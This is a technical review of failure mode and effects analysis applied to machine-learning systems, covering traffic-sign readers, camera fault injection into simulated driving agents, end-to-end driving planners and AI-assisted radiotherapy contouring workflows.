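Campean and colleagues describe a function as a transition from an input state to an output state. The analyst judges the output assuming the input was correct. Campean and colleagues follow the handbook in treating a wrong input as a failure mode of the preceding function in the chain. A cruise control that receives "30" and slows to 30 has worked correctly, so if the sign was misread, the failure belongs in the sign reader's analysis.

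Without this rule, an analyst could record one misread sign as a failure of the sign reader, the cruise control and the brakes, and so count it three times when adding up the criticality numbers.

For a neural network, the rule only works if a correct image has been defined. The paper names resolution, colour and frame rate as the attributes to specify. If an out-of-focus lens leaves the image below the required resolution, the camera has failed, but if the image meets the specification and the network misreads the sign, the network has failed. Misreading an image that an attacker has altered imperceptibly is also a network failure, because the image still meets the specification for all three attributes.

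The camera's input comes directly from the road, so if a sticker covers part of the 8 on an 80 sign, there is no earlier item to assign the failure to. The handbook treats such outside influences separately, as noise factors, and Campean and colleagues recommend analysing them alongside the failure modes.

The rule can hide a weakness in the receiving function. A limit of 30 on an open motorway is implausible, and the cruise control could compare it with a map before braking. But if the analyst always assumes correct inputs to the cruise control, nothing on its worksheet will show that this check is missing. The Tempe crash shows why this matters, since the easiest repair was probably in the code that received the label. One solution is to require the cruise control to reject implausible limits, so that accepting one counts as a failure mode of the cruise control itself.

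### How late is too late?

Campean and colleagues also want analysts to define a failure mode without considering its effect, because they argue that looking at both at once could bias the judgement of the effects. This is hard to do for a correct limit that arrives late. They class it as intermittent function if something can compensate for the delay, and as no function if the delay is significant. They note that Avizienis and colleagues (2004), in an older taxonomy of computer failures, suggest grading delays by their consequences, which conflicts with defining the failure mode without considering its effect.

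Some numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h towards a 50 sign and should brake at 2 m/s². It needs the limit about 75 m before the sign, and each second of delay costs 22 m:

| Delay | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 second | 53 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 31 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 9 m | 17.6 m/s² (impossible) |

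When the sign reader's output is two seconds late, the classification of the failure depends on how hard the cruise control may brake. With a limit of 5 m/s², the car can compensate for the delay and the failure is intermittent function, but with a limit of 3 m/s² it cannot, and the failure is no function. Changing this limit in the braking software would therefore change how the failure is classified, even though the sign reader had not changed.

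The paper's solution is to put both the target and the grading of delays into the timing specification. For this example, the specification might require the component to report the limit 75 m before the sign and class anything more than one second late as no function. Engineers still need to know how the car brakes to choose those figures, so the classification still depends on effects. But they consider those effects only once, when they write the specification, and two analysts who use it will classify the same delay in the same way.

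However, a fixed number of seconds is a crude specification. At 60 km/h, a car that gets the limit three seconds late still has 25 m left and needs to decelerate at only 1.7 m/s² to slow to 50 km/h. A minimum distance for each approach speed would work better.

The only timing constraint in the case study is that the sign reader must process each image before the next one arrives. At 30 images a second, that allows 33 milliseconds. A single image that takes 40 milliseconds violates the constraint, but the car travels only a few centimetres in the extra time. If every image takes 40 milliseconds and the software skips none, the backlog grows, and after a minute the sign reader is working on images that are 10 seconds old. Campean and colleagues ask analysts to distinguish failures that occur once from those that occur several times or permanently, and that distinction is necessary here.

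The handbook's own "delayed function" is a simpler option, though oddly their classification of late information does not use it. An analyst could write "correct limit, two seconds late" as the failure mode and record the braking in the effect columns.

### One box or four

Campean and colleagues first treat the sign reader as a single function, before anyone has chosen an architecture. Its input is the road scene, and its outputs are the speed limit and distance. They then split this function into lower-level ones.

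The split changes what counts as a local effect. The rows below are illustrations based on the four tasks in the paper, sensing, detecting, classifying and tracking:

| Item | Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the sign reader's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader as one box | 80 sign reported as 30 | Same as the failure mode | Already at this level |
| Camera | Image out of focus | Digits illegible | Wrong limit or none |
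| Detector | Sign not found | Classifier has nothing to classify | No limit |
| Classifier | 80 sign labelled 30 | Tracker receives a wrong label | Wrong limit, if enough images agree |
| Tracker | Two signs treated as one | Labels from both signs mixed | Wrong limit or wrong distance |

If the analysis treats sign recognition as one box, the wrong limit is both the failure mode and the local effect, much as with the motor that delivers no torque. If it uses four boxes, each has its own local effect, and the wrong limit is the next-higher effect.

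Some failures are visible only after the split. Suppose the classifier misreads an 80 sign as 30 in one image and reads it correctly in the next nine, and the tracker goes with the majority. The one-box analysis records no failure, because the output is correct, but the four-box analysis records a classifier failure with a local effect and no effect one level up. Developers can see from that row that the system depends on the tracker's vote. If someone later shortens the vote to make the sign reader faster, a single misread image can make the car brake.

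Detection and classification may also not be separate components. Many object detectors do both in a single network, so there may be no signal between the two steps to measure. The two rows are still useful as descriptions of functions, but a tester can check them only through the network's final output.

### Ranking misreadings by severity

Each pair of a true sign and a misreading can have its own effect, so misclassification covers many failure modes in a sign classifier. Engineers have already tried FMEA on classifiers. Rick Salay, Matt Angus and Krzysztof Czarnecki presented *A safety analysis method for perceptual components in automated driving* at a software reliability conference in 2019. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) describes their work as an FMEA of a classification model with an automated driving case study.

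*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives every misreading its own severity. Its worksheet has eight failure modes and a single effect column. Under the rules of Campean and colleagues, only three of the eight are distinct failures of the sign reader's output: a wrong class, no output and a late output. Hardware failures and cyberattacks are causes. A missing camera image and a late wake-up signal are failures of whatever should have supplied those inputs. The remaining entry, misclassification of images altered by an attacker, repeats the wrong-class failure with a specific cause.

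The effect column also mixes levels. For missing camera images, it lists an unresponsive sign reader and an effect on the vehicle's actions, but not the intermediate effect on cruise control.

The analysis of wrong classes is much more detailed. Gao and colleagues rate each misreading on three levels:

- Level 0: no safety risk, such as a pedestrian crossing sign read as a school crossing.
- Level 1: minor effects that are unlikely to cause an accident.
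- Level 2: a possible serious accident, such as a 30 sign read as 80.

A 60 sign read as 120 and a 120 sign read as 60 are both rated level 2. The obvious dangers are speeding in the first case and sudden braking in the second. A 30 read as 50 is also level 2, but a 50 read as 30 is only level 1. These ratings are the authors' judgements, and the paper does not trace the misreadings through a cruise control or state the car's speed. If the car only displayed the limit, a 120 read as 60 would hardly justify level 2.

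Each level 1 misreading counts for 1 point and each level 2 misreading for 10, and the risk score is the total points divided by the number of test images. Conventional FMEA also rates the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm, but the risk score omits this rating because the system works in real time. The safety score is 1 / (1 + risk), so a system with no harmful misreadings scores 100%.

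Three networks were trained on a public set of German traffic signs, and the set's 12,630 test images were split in half. One half was used to set the weight of each network's vote, with lower-risk networks getting more weight, and the other half was used to test the result. In "soft" voting, the system adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each sign, instead of counting one vote per network.

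| System | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors | Safety score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45 | 155 | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| VGG16 | 20 | 62 | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 | 27 | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Majority vote | 17 | 56 | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Soft vote | 14 | 47 | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Weighted soft vote | 11 | 24 | 97.9% | 98.4% |

The weighted soft vote has the fewest errors at both levels, so its first place does not depend on the choice of 10 points for a serious misreading. That choice does affect how the soft vote compares with EfficientNetB0, because the soft vote is safer at 10 points but EfficientNetB0 would be safer at 5.

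The gain over the best single network is small, at six fewer serious misreadings in 6,315 images. When Gao and colleagues split the images again for another experiment, the weighted soft vote made 14 serious misreadings and EfficientNetB0 made 16, but the vote made slightly more minor ones. They also tested a weighted vote that didn't use the probabilities. EfficientNetB0's weight in that vote was 0.573, more than the other two networks' combined, so its answer always won.

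The weighted soft vote's advantage is clearer under attack. Gao and colleagues altered the images slightly, in repeated steps designed to mislead the networks. In the milder version of this attack, EfficientNetB0's accuracy fell from 98% to 55% and its serious misreadings rose from 16 to 118, while the vote made 48 serious misreadings. The paper mostly compares the vote with AlexNet, the weakest network, which made 539. Even the vote was right only 62% of the time, which is far too low for a system that controls a car's speed.

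The figures have two limits when used as failure probabilities in an FMECA. They depend on how often each sign appears in the test set, which may differ from how often a car encounters it. They also cover only misread signs, not the missed signs that drivers complained about, because every image in the test set shows a sign.

The majority vote produces no answer when all three networks disagree, so Gao and colleagues then use AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet is the least accurate of the three. This replaces "no output" with an output that may well be wrong, and their worksheet lists these as separate failure modes with different effects. With no output, a cruise control would probably hold its speed, whereas a wrong limit could make it brake or accelerate. Which is safer depends on the road and the traffic, and cannot be determined from the accuracy figures.

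## Camera faults injected into a learned driving agent

An accuracy test measures only the network's output, so the analyst still has to judge what the car will do next. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, replaced part of that judgement with a simulation. They used FMEA to list the ways a car's camera can fail, then fed images with those failures to a driving agent, a program that drives a simulated car, and counted the collisions.

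### Twenty-six failures and two effects

The FMEA divides the camera into five components. Light passes through the lens and then the Bayer filter, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters that lets the camera record colour. The image sensor turns the light into raw data, which the image signal processor turns into a finished picture. The camera body protects the electronics.

| Component | Failures | Effect at the camera's output |
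|---|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare, rain | Altered image |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, ice, salt water, heat | Altered image or none |
| Lens and camera body | Sand, wind | Altered image |
| Lens and camera body | Water | No image |
| Camera body | Electrical overload | Altered image or none |
| Bayer filter | Filter not working | Altered image |
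| Image sensor | Banding, bright lines, dead pixels, spots | Altered image |
| Image signal processor | Missing colour reconstruction, noise reduction, sharpening, or correction of colour fringes or lens distortion | Altered image |
| Image signal processor | No response | No image |

Ceccarelli and Secci's paper analysis gives a lens covered in ice and a single dead pixel the same entry, "altered image". In FMECA terms this is a local effect, and the analysis lists no other kind. It also omits severity and likelihood ratings, because they found no reference data to support them. This was sensible, since how much a scratched lens matters depends on the program that uses the picture and can't be worked out from the camera's design.

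### From image to path in one network

The driving tests used an agent from *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The title refers to the agent's training, in which one network first learned to drive from a map that showed the true positions of all road users. A second network, which sees only a camera image, then learned to copy the first. Only the second network drives in the tests.

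It takes one 384-by-160-pixel image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It outputs five waypoints, which are points on the road for the car to drive through. Two conventional controllers turn the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.

The network therefore does the work of the detector, tracker and planner in the earlier examples, and only the control of the car is separate. The agent produces no list of objects and processes each image separately, so it has no memory like the tracker's to keep track of a pedestrian across a gap.

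The effect of a bad set of waypoints depends on the controller, which calculates the average speed needed to pass through them. The network slows the car by placing the waypoints closer together, but the controller applies the brakes only if the calculated speed is below 2 km/h. If a blurred image leads the network to space the waypoints for 5 km/h when it should have stopped the car, the car coasts instead of braking.

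Ceccarelli and Secci ran the agent in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They made 50 runs on straight roads, 50 with one turn and 50 on longer routes, first with clean images and then with each of 17 faults. The 2,700 runs took about 80 hours of simulated driving. In runs with a fault, it altered every image. A run failed if the car hit something or arrived too late.

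### Which faults did the harm

The car had 4 collisions in 150 runs with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding (faint stripes across the picture), so these two faults made almost no difference. The five worst faults were a completely black image, heavy blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens.

Even with a black image, the car completed some of the straight runs. It drove ahead blindly, and nothing was in the way.

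Most collisions happened in turns, while the agent usually avoided a vehicle directly in front. Some runs ended without a collision because the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again. A worksheet should list a stranded car as a separate end effect, since it is usually less dangerous than a crash.

A longer version of the study also tested six object detectors on images with camera faults. The scores below are average precision, which combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

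| Fault | Object detectors (86–90% on clean images) | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| One dead pixel | At most 4 points lower | 5 collisions |
| Banding | At most 4 points lower | 6 collisions |
| Broken lens | 82–89% on average | Among the five worst |
| Heavy blur | Below 60% | Among the five worst |
| Bayer filter not working | Below 10% for four of the six | Not among the five worst |

An analyst who predicted the driving results from the detector scores would have been wrong on two of these five rows. Training may explain the Bayer filter result, because Chen and colleagues trained their agent on images with randomly altered colours, and none of the detectors had such training. But the agent's training images also included blur and noise, and both faults still caused many collisions. For the broken lens, the agent was tested with only one of the 16 scratch patterns used on the detectors,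 perhaps one of the worse ones.

Ceccarelli and Secci interpret one result inconsistently. They describe the agent as robust to 200 dead pixels, but later cite its collisions under the same fault as evidence that small faults matter.

They also warn that the results depend on the application. The agent dates from 2019 and used a tiny image from a single camera, so the ranking of faults is now mainly of historical interest, though the method remains more useful.

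### Fault injection and expert judgement

Engineers call this method fault injection. In its full form it has four steps:

1. Run the whole loop without a fault and record every signal that passes between the parts.
2. Repeat the run with one signal altered, for example with every camera image blurred.
3. Let the car respond, so that its new position changes what the camera sees next.
4. Compare the two recordings at each interface and at vehicle level.

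In a modular car, the results of the comparison can go almost directly into the effect columns, with changes in the detector's list under "local" and changes in the perception subsystem's output under "next-higher". The comparison best isolates the fault's effects just after the fault begins, because once the two cars are in different places, their cameras would record different scenes even without the fault.

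Czarnecki and Kuwajima first injected errors inside a mathematical model. To check them, they injected a fault by deleting a vehicle from the messages between the detector and the tracker.

An expert can fill in the same columns much faster, but can't reliably predict how a network will respond to a strange picture. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Apollo, Baidu's modular driving software. When a colour fault tinted the picture light red, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red and stopped. When the tint was light yellow, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on. An expert would probably have written "wrong colours" and might well have listed no further effects.

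Tian and colleagues used FMEA to define 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, and tested each in 100 simulated scenarios. They counted a scenario only if Apollo completed it safely without the fault, and searched for the fault settings most likely to cause trouble. A broken camera lens led to a safety violation in 34 scenarios on average, but mist on the lens led to almost none. A misaligned camera caused violations in only 0.6 scenarios on average, while a misaligned lidar caused them in 95.

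These figures can't serve as *β*, because the search looked for the worst settings and because a violation can be a collision, a blocked road user, a traffic offence or a failure to arrive. The team also tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real car, with cardboard boxes as the other traffic, and succeeded in 60% of cases for a covered lens and 92% for strong light.

They criticise Ceccarelli and Secci for not checking whether the injected fault caused each violation. The criticism is correct for any single crash but weaker for the totals, because the runs without injected faults show how many collisions to expect anyway.

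A larger weakness of fault injection is that it shows effects only in the scenarios testers chose, which may not include the worst one. A tester who tried the black image only on empty, straight roads could have concluded it was harmless. Even 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 6%.

The end effect also depends on how strong the fault is. In tests of a driving model that works from images and text, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a collision rate of 0.14% under moderate darkness, the same as in clean conditions, but 0.46% under severe darkness. An analyst who sees a collision in simulation therefore has good reason to enter "collision" in the end-effect column, but a run without one is only weak evidence for entering "none".

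Testers can also skip the camera and the detector. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the object information on its way to the control module of a simulated car, which had to cross a junction through gaps in the traffic. They compared 8,695 normal runs with 9,661 runs in which the injection was switched on:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs |
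|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The true effects are probably larger than those in the table. In about half of the injection runs, a single random draw at the start determined whether the error occurred at all, with an average probability of 18%. About four in five of those runs therefore contained no error, but the table still includes them.

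Nascimento and colleagues also report that the average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 m to 7.0 m. This result is doubtful because, in their statistical analysis, nearly all of the change depended on whether the injection module was on, and very little on how often it injected an error. The runs with the module on therefore probably differed in some other way. The number of collisions, however, depended strongly on the error probability.

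Both studies used modular systems, so the teams could have measured intermediate effects, but their results cover only the vehicle level. Nascimento and colleagues logged the throttle and brake commands but didn't use them in their analysis, so a reader can't tell whether the car chose the wrong gap or braked too late.

### The missing middle column

The agent of Chen and colleagues has no tracker output or separate plan to record. An analyst who wants to use the three-column worksheet can define the levels in at least three ways. These rows are illustrations for a network whose path leads through a pedestrian:

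| Definition of the levels | Local effect | Next-higher effect | End effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network as one item | Waypoints lead through the pedestrian | Same as the end effect | Car hits the pedestrian |
| Auxiliary output as a stand-in | Network's written explanation describes the lane as clear | Waypoints lead through the pedestrian | Car hits the pedestrian |
| Levels by function | Pedestrian not perceived | No plan to stop | Car hits the pedestrian |

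Treating the network as one item leaves two meaningful levels of effect, the path and what the car does. Testers can check both against a recording, and two levels are enough for ECSS.

An analyst can still learn a good deal from two levels of effects. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) tested three vision-language-action models, large networks that produce a path from camera images and text. They covered the nearest road user in the image with simulated dirt or glare. As a control, they moved the covering to the far side of the same image.

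With clean images, 16.1% of the paths planned by the model AutoVLA hit something. The rate was 20.9% when dirt hid the road user and 16.9% when the dirt was elsewhere. In 92% of the scenes where a collision occurred only when the road user was hidden, the planned path was longer than the one planned from clean images. Another model, Qwen-Drive, planned to go slower instead, and its collision rate hardly changed. "Plans to speed up" and "plans to slow down" are useful local effects, and both can be identified from the planned path alone.

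AutoVLA reads four frames per camera, covering the last 1.5 seconds. Strong glare in all four raised the collision rate to 20.9%, but glare in only the latest frame left it at 16.6%. The older frames apparently acted as a compensating provision, partly filling the role of a tracker's memory.

These results are limited because the tests were "open loop". Guo and Song compared each planned path with recorded traffic, but no car drove it, and a real car would plan again a moment later. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), standard open-loop scores barely change when researchers remove the perception input, because the car's own motion mostly determines the scores. Guo and Song reduce this problem by comparing each scene with itself.

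Their control, glare away from the road user, also had more effect than they suggest, raising Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 2.8 points. Fog raised that model's rate by 8.7 points in the main set of scenes but had no effect in about 600 others, where the rate was 5.2% with and without fog. An analyst with only one of these sets would have been too confident about the effect entered in the fog row.

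The main objection to using two levels is that the FMECA row doesn't help find the cause. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniSTPA* that treating the whole model as one controller hides the hazards in its individual functions. If the planned path leads through a pedestrian, the network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected them and planned badly, and the two problems probably need different training data.

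Some driving networks also produce auxiliary outputs, such as object boxes, maps or written explanations, which seem to offer some view of the network's internal workings. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether written explanations can reveal a bad path. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images of 1,996 driving scenarios and gave the altered images to Alpamayo R1, a model that explains each path in a sentence.

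The path moved by 4.1 m on average when the explanation stayed the same and by 21.8 m when it changed. These distances accumulate over the 64 points of the path, so 21.8 m corresponds to roughly 2.7 m per point. In one typical failure, the explanation changed from keeping a distance to the vehicle ahead to driving on because nothing needed attention. This change would fit well in the next-higher effect column.

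But the explanation does not reliably indicate whether the path has changed. About a third of the larger path changes came with no change in the explanation. In darkness, 39% of the explanations changed, although the average path error grew by only 5 cm. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is a correlation, and that the explanation and the path may both depend on the same earlier signals without one controlling the other. This study was also open loop, so it measured changes in paths and explanations but not crashes.

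Other auxiliary outputs have the same weakness. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes ParaDrive, which learns perception, prediction and planning side by side but keeps only the planning part when it drives. The car produces no object boxes while driving, so they can't be an intermediate effect. An auxiliary output belongs in the effect column only if changing it also changes the path. Otherwise it fits better under "detection method", as a possible warning sign.

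Defining the levels by function avoids tying the worksheet to one design. Kou and colleagues divide a highway driving model into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and look for unsafe behaviour within and between these functions. With these divisions, the same rows could describe a modular car and its end-to-end successor, which makes it easier to see whether the redesign removed a hazard.

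Their analysis assumes a network that keeps these functions in separate modules, even though the developers train them together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that end-to-end training still allows explicit interfaces such as object lists or candidate paths. Where the modules exchange only dense arrays of numbers, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes, the boundary exists but an engineer can't directly read what crosses it. The agent of Chen and colleagues has no such boundary, so "pedestrian not perceived" would be a guess about its inner workings, and two analysts could easily guess differently.

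Guo and Song's control partly tests such guesses. If hiding the pedestrian changes the path but hiding an equal area elsewhere doesn't, the path depended on seeing the pedestrian. This supports an entry such as "path no longer accounts for the pedestrian", even if no one knows where in the network the information was lost.

For the agent in the Florence study, the two-level row is the safest choice, with any functional explanation kept in the remarks column until someone has tested it. Ceccarelli and Secci could also have filled in the local effect, because the agent calculated five waypoints for every image, but they report only collisions and completed runs.

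## Effects along a process: radiotherapy contouring and model training

In a process FMEA, the items are steps of work, such as scanning a patient or cleaning a dataset, rather than parts of a machine or functions of a network. A failure mode is a way for a step to go wrong. One step does not contain another, so a failure affects the next step instead of a higher assembly. The downstream effect therefore belongs in the middle column, although putting it there is a mistake for a detector and a tracker.

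Radiotherapy departments often use process FMEA. Before they treat a tumour, they take a CT scan and outline on it the target, which is the tumour plus nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells, and the organs that the beams should spare. Clinicians call these outlines contours, and neural networks now draw many of them. Most departments that use FMEA follow a version that Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine published in 2016.

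### Three scores and their product

Task Group 100 scores every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, give the ends of each scale:

| Score | What it rates | 1 means | 10 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence (O) | How often the failure happens | Less than 0.01% of the time | More than 5% of the time |
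| Severity (S) | How bad the consequence is | No effect | Catastrophic |
| Detection (D) | How likely the failure is to go unnoticed | Less than 0.01% | More than 20% |

A high D means the failure is hard to detect, although many papers call this score "detectability". The risk priority number (RPN) is O × S × D and ranges from 1 to 1,000. Like the Department of Defense's criticality number, it is used to rank failures, but it multiplies scores instead of probabilities and includes the chance of catching the failure.

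Mercolli and colleagues illustrate the method with a generic workflow in which a model marks tumours on a scan and physicians then decide on the treatment. These are six of their rows:

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Faulty prediction | Hardware failure | Faulty output | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model | Faulty prediction | Model not robust | Faulty output | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
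| Model | Faulty prediction | Improper input | Faulty output | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Physicians | Faulty interpretation | Faulty model output | Patient harmed | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Physicians | Faulty interpretation | Human error | Patient harmed | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Treatment | Wrong treatment | Error in applying it | Patient harmed | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The rows connect in the same way as the detector and perception sheets, since "faulty output" is the effect in the model's rows and a cause in the physicians' row. The occurrence scores are less consistent. A faulty output cannot mislead the physicians more often than it occurs, yet it scores 6 as a cause and at most 3 in the model's own rows. The 6 may be the sum of 1, 3 and 2, but these scores can't be added because the scale covers a 500-fold range in nine steps, so each point roughly doubles the number of failures. The three causes together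 would score about 4.

Mercolli and colleagues warn against using their values as a reference, so this matters little for their argument. But it shows how easily numbers along a chain become inconsistent when an analyst scores each step separately.

Because the RPN is a product, it can also rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. An improper input of severity 5 gets an RPN of 30, while a treatment error of severity 10 gets 20. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026) therefore tries out a ranking that puts severity first, which AIAG and VDA had already introduced.

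### From a wrong outline to a recurring tumour

*Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (2025) found fragmented contours, errors on scans taken with a contrast agent, and contours that ran well into a neighbouring organ.

Suppose the software draws a bladder target 10 mm short on one side. The error then passes through these steps:

1. An oncologist reviews the contour and corrects it, corrects part of it, or overlooks the error.
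2. The planner adds a safety margin around the contour, mainly to allow for movement, and software shapes the radiation dose to fit the enlarged outline.
3. The treatment machine delivers that dose correctly, session after session.
4. A strip of the target gets too little radiation, and the tumour may grow back from there.

If the contour is too large instead, healthy tissue such as the bowel gets a dose meant for the tumour.

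Step 2 is a weak check for the error. The planning software measures the dose inside the contour, so a plan made for the wrong contour can meet every dose criterion. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) found that the measured coverage of the target fell when they kept a plan fixed and swapped in slightly different prostate contours. But when they made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the hospital's criteria.

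This is a good reason to check contours before looking at the dose, as *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (2026) proposes. A better check compares the contour with something that doesn't depend on it. In *Operating procedures, risk management and challenges* (2021), the two highest-ranked risks concerned contouring. One was a wrong automatic contour of the patient's skin, which makes the dose calculation wrong. The team added a visual check and an automatic comparison of each beam's path length with its earlier value.

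### What hospital teams ranked highest

The broadest recent analysis is *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues, 2025). Eight European centres scored the same imaginary workflow, in which software does everything between the CT scan and a final review by an oncologist and a physicist. Each centre's team included at least one oncologist, one radiation therapist and two physicists, and started from a shared list of failure modes to which it could add its own.

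To make the centres comparable, De Kerf and colleagues divided each score by the highest score that centre had given, so the resulting risk lies between 0 and 1. They then took the riskiest failure mode in each step and averaged over the centres:

| Step | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Final human review | 0.46 |
| Automatic contouring | 0.44 |
| Automatic planning | 0.25 |
| CT scan | 0.25 |
| Assigning the patient to the workflow | 0.18 |
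| Software that runs the workflow | 0.07 |

The gap between the top two failures is far smaller than the variation between centres, so their order is not meaningful. They are also part of the same danger, because harm to the patient requires both a bad contour and a review that misses it.

The effect categories are less useful for tracing a chain. De Kerf and colleagues sorted all effects into eight groups, including "inadequate quality auto-segmentation", "suboptimal treatment plan created" and "incorrect treatment delivered". These three can be consecutive stages of a single error, so an effect's group depends partly on how far the analysts traced the error. None of the eight groups is harm to the patient.

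The workflow was imaginary, so the analysis led to recommendations (more training, and automatic checks to support the final review) rather than changes in a clinic. Analyses of real systems show more of what happens afterwards. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based contouring and planning system from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, has been analysed three times. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first two analyses. The 2019 analysis found 68 failure modes, and its team lowered the RPNs with a programme of quality checks. The 2022 analysis found 290, 126 of them unique to automation, and a simpler interface and better training lowered both the average and the highest RPN. The largest group of the 290 concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours, according to *Clinical adoption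 of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*.

For the third analysis, Nair and colleagues asked four language models to propose failure modes that the earlier teams had missed. The team of physicists, software developers and quality engineers kept 79 of 190 suggestions and scored them itself. The top three were:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check bypassed | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
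| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| No one designated to validate contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

In all three, the review fails because people assume the software or a colleague has done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found these failures plausible, although they said their own centres assign the checks clearly. Nair and colleagues conclude that training should make clear who is responsible for what.

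The language models gave the same 79 failure modes an average RPN of 110, against the team's 36. Nair and colleagues take this as a reason for experts to do the scoring. They may be right, but some of the team's experts also helped to develop the system, and the study does not compare either set of scores with recorded errors.

*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff reports were used to revise an FMEA at the University Hospital in Würzburg, where a machine proposes new contours at each session while the patient lies on the couch. The original FMEA, done before the first treatment, listed 122 failure modes. After a year and 400 such sessions, nine oncologists, physicists and therapists revised the list to 111, using 126 irregularities that staff had reported. The most common irregularity, with 24 reports, was a proposed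 target contour that was not good enough.

As a result, "software-generated target volumes incorrect" moved into the top 20, with an RPN of 43. Wrong edits by the person correcting the contours ranked higher, at 51. The team estimated that a more robust way of defining the target would cut the RPN for incorrect software-generated volumes to 14, but that a check by a second person would only reduce the RPN for wrong edits to 49.

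For Houston's Radiation Planning Assistant, a wrong automatic target contour has an RPN of 270, six times the Würzburg figure. The ratio does not measure relative danger, because the Würzburg team used a different scale and has an oncologist at the machine. The published lists of failures are worth reusing, but *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025), which collected published failure modes including 79 high-risk ones in contouring, warns against using the published scores for any analysis.

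### How often reviewers catch a wrong contour

All of these D scores are guesses about people. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tested them for the Radiation Planning Assistant by planting errors in five of every ten plans. Eight experienced physicists reviewed plans first without and then with a checklist. Fourteen trainee physicists (residents) did so either with it or without it. One of the planted errors was a target that did not match the prescription:

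| Reviewers | All planted errors caught | Wrong target caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, no checklist | 27 of 40 (68%) | 50% |
| Physicists, checklist | 35 of 40 (88%) | 100% |
| Residents, no checklist | 21 of 40 (53%) | 0% |
| Residents, checklist | 21 of 30 (70%) | 17% |

The checklist probably helps, though the physicists also had more practice by the time they used it, and the residents' improvement was not statistically significant. Reviewers in a clinic are likely to do worse than these reviewers did, because far fewer than half of the plans they see contain errors. Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, found very few gross failures when they ran a contouring product on 500 head and neck patients. This supports a low occurrence score, but such rare failures also give reviewers little reason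 to stay alert.

A second test went worse. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) told participants only that the test was about how easy the system was to use. The first physicist caught one of two planted contour errors and pointed out that physicists would hardly check a target at this stage, because that is the oncologist's job. The team therefore dropped the target error from the test. None of the other physicists noticed the remaining error, a contour with ten slices missing. The team no longer counts this step as a check on contours and relies on the oncologist's review before final approval.

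In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians correct bladder targets that software had carried over from an earlier scan. The earlier scan, with its correct contour, was displayed beside the new scan. Each physician saw the same cases with contours from a better and a worse algorithm, without knowing which was which. The team measured the result on 13 stretches of contour where the algorithms differed by more than 5 mm.

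The physicians did not fully correct the errors, so the final contour depended on the one they started from. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the contour that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, 70% of the error remained. The most effective physician removed 57% of the error, and the least effective removed none. Physicians with more than two years of experience did somewhat better than the beginners.

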